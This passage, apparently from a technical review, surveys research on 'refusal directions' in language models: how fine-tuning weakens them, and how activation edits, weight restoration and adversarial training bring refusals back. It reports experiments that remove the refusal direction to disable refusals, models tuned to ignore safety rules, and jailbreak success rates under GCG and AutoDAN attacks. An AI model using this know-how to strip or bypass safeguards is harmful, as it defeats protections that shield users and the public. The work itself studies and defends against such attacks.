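where $\bar w$ is the average of the rows of $W$. For an input $x$, the edit adds $\alpha(\bar w^{\top}x)\,\hat r$, and $\bar w^{\top}x$ is simply the average coordinate of the matrix's output. That number has no obvious connection with harm. ROSI may therefore owe its low rate of false refusals more to a modest strength than to recognising harmful requests. In eight of nine aligned models, compliance with harmless Alpaca instructions fell by less than 4 points or rose, and in the smallest one it fell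 by 7.2.

They also tried ROSI on four Dolphin models, which had been fine-tuned to ignore safety rules. They computed the direction from each Dolphin model itself, either as it was or with a system prompt telling it to reject harmful requests, which they removed before testing. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 rated safe.

| Dolphin model | Before | Direction computed without the safety prompt | Direction computed with the safety prompt |
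|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 23.5% | 18.4% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0% | 33.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 65.8% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4% | 47.8% | 92.0% |

When the direction was computed without the safety prompt, the edit made three of the four models less safe. This supports the warning that a re-estimated direction may not be a refusal direction once a model has stopped refusing. Prompting the model to refuse while computing the direction solves much of that problem, which shows that these models had kept some ability to refuse that wasn't visible in their normal behaviour. However, the edit gave little protection against attacks. The edited 8B Llama model gave only safe answers to the plain harmful requests, but one set of jailbreaks still succeeded 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%.

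### Restoring more than one direction

Fine-tuning changes more than the refusal signal, so a repair might work better if it reversed the whole average change. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, tried this on Gemma3-4B, a model that accepts both images and text. They fine-tuned it on 1,500 examples of racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. Its answers to unrelated questions about images then became harmful too. Its misalignment score, which an AI judge assigned on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 1.4 to 70.7.

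They ran a set of prompts $P$ through both models, computed the average difference at one layer, and subtracted a multiple of it while the fine-tuned model answered:

$$c = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\left(h_F(x)-h_A(x)\right), \qquad h'_F = h_F - \alpha c .$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the average activation on those prompts would return exactly to its original value. At $\alpha = 1.1$, the score was still about 55 for interventions at either layer 20 or layer 25, so restoring the average state at one layer removed only about a fifth of the damage. Raising $\alpha$ to 1.7 lowered the score to 50.4 at layer 20 but increased it to 69.1 at layer 25, probably because the answers became incoherent. Fine-tuning the model again on about 2,000 harmless examples worked better, lowering the score to 40.8. These scores measure harmful content instead of refusals, and the first fine-tuning was deliberately harmful,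 so the result may not carry over to refusals lost through benign fine-tuning.

An average also ignores differences between requests. Copying the outputs of selected attention heads from the original model, for the same request, would avoid this. It restores whatever those heads contribute in any direction, so it suits damage spread across several directions. But it requires running both models side by side.

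#### Putting back selected weights

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, used activations only to choose which weights to restore. They averaged the activations on 256 harmful prompts, two-thirds of the way through the network, in both the aligned and the fine-tuned model. They calculated which weight changes would reduce the angle between the two averages. A weight was a candidate for restoration if its change would move it towards its aligned value. In each round, they reset the most influential 0.2% of weights to their aligned values. They ran up to 20 rounds, stopping early if the model got more than 5% worse at the task it had been fine-tuned for.

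Across 125 fine-tuned models, the share of harmful questions that a model answered fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and task performance fell by 2.9% on average. The models were made by fine-tuning five chat models on five task datasets, most of them with harmful examples mixed in.

Yang and colleagues call the average harmful activation a "harmful direction" and report that, after the repair, it had a cosine of 0.99 with the original model's. But they don't subtract the harmless average, so this vector includes whatever all requests have in common. In the original Gemma 2B, the harmful and harmless averages had a cosine of 0.81, so 0.99 is weaker evidence of recovery than it would be for the difference between the two averages. After the repair, the two averages in that model had a cosine of 0.97, so the activations for harmless requests had moved closer to those for harmful ones. Yang and colleagues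 think this is why some repaired models refused more harmful requests than the original did, but it could just as well make models refuse harmless requests.

### What a successful repair proves

As the earlier worked example showed, a large enough addition can bring refusals back after shrinkage, rotation or a bypass, so a successful repair doesn't show why the model stopped refusing, or even that it ever lost a refusal signal. The Safety Direction Adapter raised Aegis-SFT-DPO's average score across safety, cyber misuse, harmless requests and general ability by 6.5 points, although that model had a cosine of 0.18 with the chat model and probably never received the chat training. The adapter raised the average by 0.1 points for Sushi-Coder, which had a cosine of 0.97 and had lost much of its safety.

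SPECTRA's success on the Gemma finance model is somewhat more informative, because the edit depends mainly on what the layer already writes along the original direction. The model must have kept some refusal signal for the edit to amplify, and its later layers must have responded when the signal grew. A complete rotation or a complete bypass is therefore unlikely. The result is compatible with shrinkage or with a partial bypass that a stronger signal could overcome.

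Restoring each request's projection onto the refusal direction to exactly its value in the aligned model would distinguish between these explanations. No published study seems to have done this. Full-state patching also restores the rest of the activation, so it can't isolate the effect of the refusal direction.

The closest experiment is a side comparison by Yang and colleagues. They took the aligned model's average activation on harmful prompts, subtracted the fine-tuned model's average, and added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations at a strength of 1. This restores the average projection for harmful prompts on every direction, including the refusal direction. The share of harmful questions that the model answered fell from 56.4% to 20.1%. Judging by the starting figures, this was a Llama-2 7B model fine-tuned to detect AI-written text on data that included 1,500 harmful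 examples. The original chat model had answered none of the harmful questions, so the addition recovered about two-thirds of the lost refusals.

That is decent evidence that the change in average activations caused much of the loss in this model. The remaining third might come from changes in later layers, or from requests that had moved further than the average, since every request received the same correction. The correction also affected harmless inputs, and the model's score on its own task fell from 94.3 to 86.6. Yang and colleagues also tried keeping only the part of the correction at right angles to the average harmless activation and doubling its strength. This lowered the harmful rate to 3.4% and the task score to 74.3, but neither version of the correction isolates the refusal direction.

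## Training that restores or strengthens refusal

Training designed to restore a model's refusals can clearly do so without restoring its old refusal direction, and ordinary fine-tuning may do the same by accident. A changed direction is therefore not in itself a sign of damage.

### Refusals return while the edit stays in place

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, removed the refusal direction from the weights of five chat models and then fully fine-tuned them on ordinary data. They used a version of Arditi and colleagues' permanent edit,

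$$W' = W - a\,\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W,$$

which stops a matrix $W$ from writing along $\hat r$ when $a = 1$. In the three Llama models they removed the direction completely. In Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B they chose a separate strength for each layer, to limit side effects.

They trained each edited model in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. They estimate that about 260 of these examples (0.1%) are refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) ran for about 420 steps, with a reward model scoring the edited model's own answers. The table gives refusal rates on 100 harmful requests. The last column shows unedited models that received the same supervised fine-tuning, as a control.

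| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised | Edited, then RLHF | Unedited, then supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 98% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | 79% |

Supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the edit's effect on average, and RLHF undid 2%. SOLAR recovered about three-quarters of its lost refusals when compared with an unedited SOLAR given the same training, which reached a 79% refusal rate. Its recovery seems complete only when compared with the unedited model before that training. Qwen and SOLAR recovered the most, perhaps because their edits left some of the old signal in place. The Llama models, which are the cleaner test, regained roughly half of their lost refusals.

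The comparison between the two kinds of training is weak evidence about RLHF in general, because the RLHF run used different data and a learning rate one tenth as high. RLHF also trains only on the model's own answers, so a model that hardly ever refuses produces few refusals to reward.

Glass and colleagues think that recovery depends on how strongly the training data counteract the edit. As a comparison, they strengthened a direction for short answers, which little of the OpenOrca data counteracts. On average, 73% of that effect survived supervised fine-tuning. But the effect disappeared completely in SOLAR, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

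#### What the weights show

To see whether training had simply reversed the edit, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the edited matrices write along the old direction. They computed the share of that strength that came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\lVert \hat r^{\top}W_{\text{tuned}}\rVert - \lVert \hat r^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert \hat r^{\top}W_{\text{original}}\rVert - \lVert \hat r^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}.$$

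The first measure averaged 1.0% in the models that regained refusals through supervised fine-tuning, and was below 2% in every run. By a second measure, which compares the whole weight update with the reverse of the edit, training cancelled at most 0.79% of the edit.

Training changed how the matrices write along the direction more than it changed how they write along random directions. But in the Llama models, where the edit was complete, the new pattern had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the original. The edit therefore persisted, and Glass and colleagues conclude that the models regained refusal by other means.

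That conclusion is plausible, but the weights alone don't establish it, because an update's effect on the projection also depends on the matrix's inputs. Suppose the original pattern had a cosine of 0.02 with the inputs that harmful requests produce. A new pattern with 2% of the original's length could contribute just as much to the projection if it aligned exactly with those inputs. This case is extreme, but a milder version across many layers could restore part of the old signal and leave the weight measures almost unchanged.

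Glass and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether the old direction still controls the recovered refusals. They didn't measure the projection of harmful requests on the old direction, or remove the direction from the recovered models' activations to see whether the models still refuse. Either test would settle the question.

### Training a model to refuse without its direction

Two studies tested causally whether models can learn to refuse without the refusal direction. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) trained models to refuse harmful requests while removing the direction from their activations, recomputing it every four steps. Before this training, removing the direction from Llama-3-8B produced an attack success rate of 53.3%. After it, the rate was 10.4%, close to the 7.6% measured with the direction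 intact. When the model was trained on the same refusals without removing the direction, later removing it still produced a rate of 50.8%, so extra refusal training doesn't automatically give a model a way to refuse that doesn't depend on the direction.

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) trained a model in ten rounds. In each round, they searched for a direction whose removal stopped refusals, added it to a list, and trained the model to refuse with every listed direction removed. In the resulting Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions raised attack success from 0% to 1%. When they instead removed only the newest direction in each round of training, removing all ten afterwards raised attack success to 97%. Several directions that can each cause refusal are therefore not enough to protect a model, because they may depend on each other.

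This is much stronger evidence that refusal can persist without its old direction. In the successful model, adding any of three directions on its own made it refuse more than 90% of harmless requests. The last five directions barely appeared in its activations on harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suspect that refusal had moved to a nonlinear mechanism. A re-estimated direction might miss such a mechanism entirely.

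Tracking the direction while it changes can also be hard. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which describes a similar defence, reports that directions recomputed during training were very unstable and often failed the addition and removal tests. Its method therefore uses a direction computed once in advance.

### Adversarial training and a direction that seems to move

In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a model as it learned to resist attacks. They trained two copies of the base model Mistral-7B with LoRA for 500 steps, one on ordinary chat data and the other with R2D2, which adds a pool of 180 harmful requests with attack suffixes. At every step, GCG improves eight of the suffixes against the current model, and the training makes harmful answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely.

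The table's "old attacks" are GCG prompts that the researchers generated once and reused on every checkpoint. For the "new attacks", they ran GCG separately against each checkpoint. They measured false refusals on XSTest. The last column gives the layer where a search found the best direction for controlling refusal.

| R2D2 step | Old attacks succeed | New attacks succeed | False refusals | Layer of best direction |
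|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 23 |
| 100 | 0% | not tested | 100% | 24 |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 0 |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 0 |

The early checkpoints resisted every attack because they refused everything. At step 50 the model gave no useful answer to any of 60 harmless requests. As it became more useful, the attacks began to work again. AutoDAN, an attack that evolves whole jailbreak prompts, succeeded 27.0% of the time by step 500. The copy trained on chat data was much weaker against old attacks, which succeeded 57.8% of the time at step 500, but the researchers didn't run new attacks on it, so its disadvantage may be smaller than it looks.

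Lan and colleagues describe the jump from layer 24 to layer 0 as a relocation of the direction that controls refusal. Their search accepts a direction only if removing it barely changes the model's output on harmless prompts, so the jump could instead mean that directions from late layers stopped passing this filter. They note that late layers can still separate harmful from harmless requests. Searches on other fine-tuned models have also selected new layers.

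Removing a refusal direction should reduce refusals, but removing the layer-0 direction at step 500 increased them. The success rate of old attacks fell from 25.0% to 0.3%, and false refusals rose from 22.8% to 36.4%. Removing three directions at that layer raised false refusals to 96.8%. The intervention may have disturbed the input so much that the model refused by default, so these results don't show that the old mechanism had moved to the first layer.

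Lan and colleagues also argue that the amount of rotation doesn't explain how well a model resists attacks. By step 500, the subspace of the three main directions had turned by up to 53 degrees in the chat-data copy and 43 degrees in the R2D2 copy. This comparison is weaker than it seems because the main direction accounted for at least 95% of the squared length of the class gaps they measured, so the largest of the three angles may reflect a direction that hardly matters. The rotations were also measured from different starting points, step 5 for one copy and step 30 for the other.

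### Different training, different directions

Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of teaching base models to refuse. The first is supervised training on safe answers, the second adds written reasoning before each answer, and the third is ORPO, a form of preference training like DPO. The table shows attack success on 420 harmful prompts, most of them written as jailbreaks, followed by false refusals on XSTest.

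| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Every method made the models safer and turned the class gap away from the base model's. The resulting directions also differed between methods, though those from supervised training and ORPO were the most alike. In Gemma's later layers, the cosine between these two directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72, yet attacks succeeded 31.0% of the time against one model and never against the other.

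The reasoning versions had the most distinctive directions, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning produces a different kind of refusal. A simpler explanation may be that the Gemma and Qwen versions begin every answer with a reasoning block, whether or not the request is harmful, so the decision to refuse can come after the template's last token. The training data also differed, since ORPO used 11,179 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, while the other methods used 4,000 of those prompts and 16,000 everyday instructions.

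At least some of the new directions affect refusal when added back. In Gemma trained with reasoning, adding the direction at layers 22 to 26 cut jailbreak success from 36.0% to 17.2%, with little effect on general knowledge. In the supervised Llama model, however, the same kind of addition reduced accuracy on general knowledge questions from 35.5% to zero. Nobody added one method's direction to a model trained by another, a test that would show whether the directions are interchangeable.

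#### Why the wording of refusals matters

Part of the direction may come from how the training refusals begin. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, starts from the gradient of the loss on a refusal's first word $r$. At the last layer, it is

$$g = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_r,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of word $k$ and $w_k$ is the vector that the model uses to score that word. Training moves the activation against this gradient, and so towards $w_r$. If every refusal starts with "I'm sorry", every example pushes in much the same direction.

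Labunets measures the variety of openings as one divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common first word. This is 1 when all refusals start with the same word and 10 when ten first words are equally common. In OLMo-2 1B, refusals were harder to remove by deleting one direction when their openings were more varied. If larger models behave the same way, safety training could rotate the refusal direction just by teaching a model to decline in different words.

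### Where the comparison with weakened refusals fails

The successful recoveries all came from training that included refusals. Such training can replace one way of refusing with another, and the direction may change as a by-product. Benign fine-tuning often includes no refusals, so it doesn't train the model to refuse in a new way. The recovery experiments show only that a model can still refuse after its refusal direction is lost or changed. When the direction changes and refusals also fall, the change may still be part of the cause.

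The starting points also differ. Glass and colleagues disabled one direction and left the rest of the model unchanged, probably including its ability to recognise harm. Fine-tuning that weakens refusals can alter the later layers as well. Lan's and Nguyen's teams started from base models, which had no trained refusal direction to preserve.

The size of the weight update along the refusal direction doesn't show whether training strengthened or weakened refusals either. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports that harmful fine-tuning changed the weights 2.1 to 2.5 times as much along the refusal direction as along a random one. In Glass and colleagues' experiments, the ratio was 2.5 for the supervised training that restored refusals and 4.1 for the RLHF that left almost no refusals.

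A developer who finds that the original direction has weakened should therefore test whether the model still refuses before trying to restore that direction. If the model now refuses through another mechanism, adding the original direction may do little except increase false refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral model trained with safety examples may be an example, because it kept most of its refusals without its re-estimated direction.
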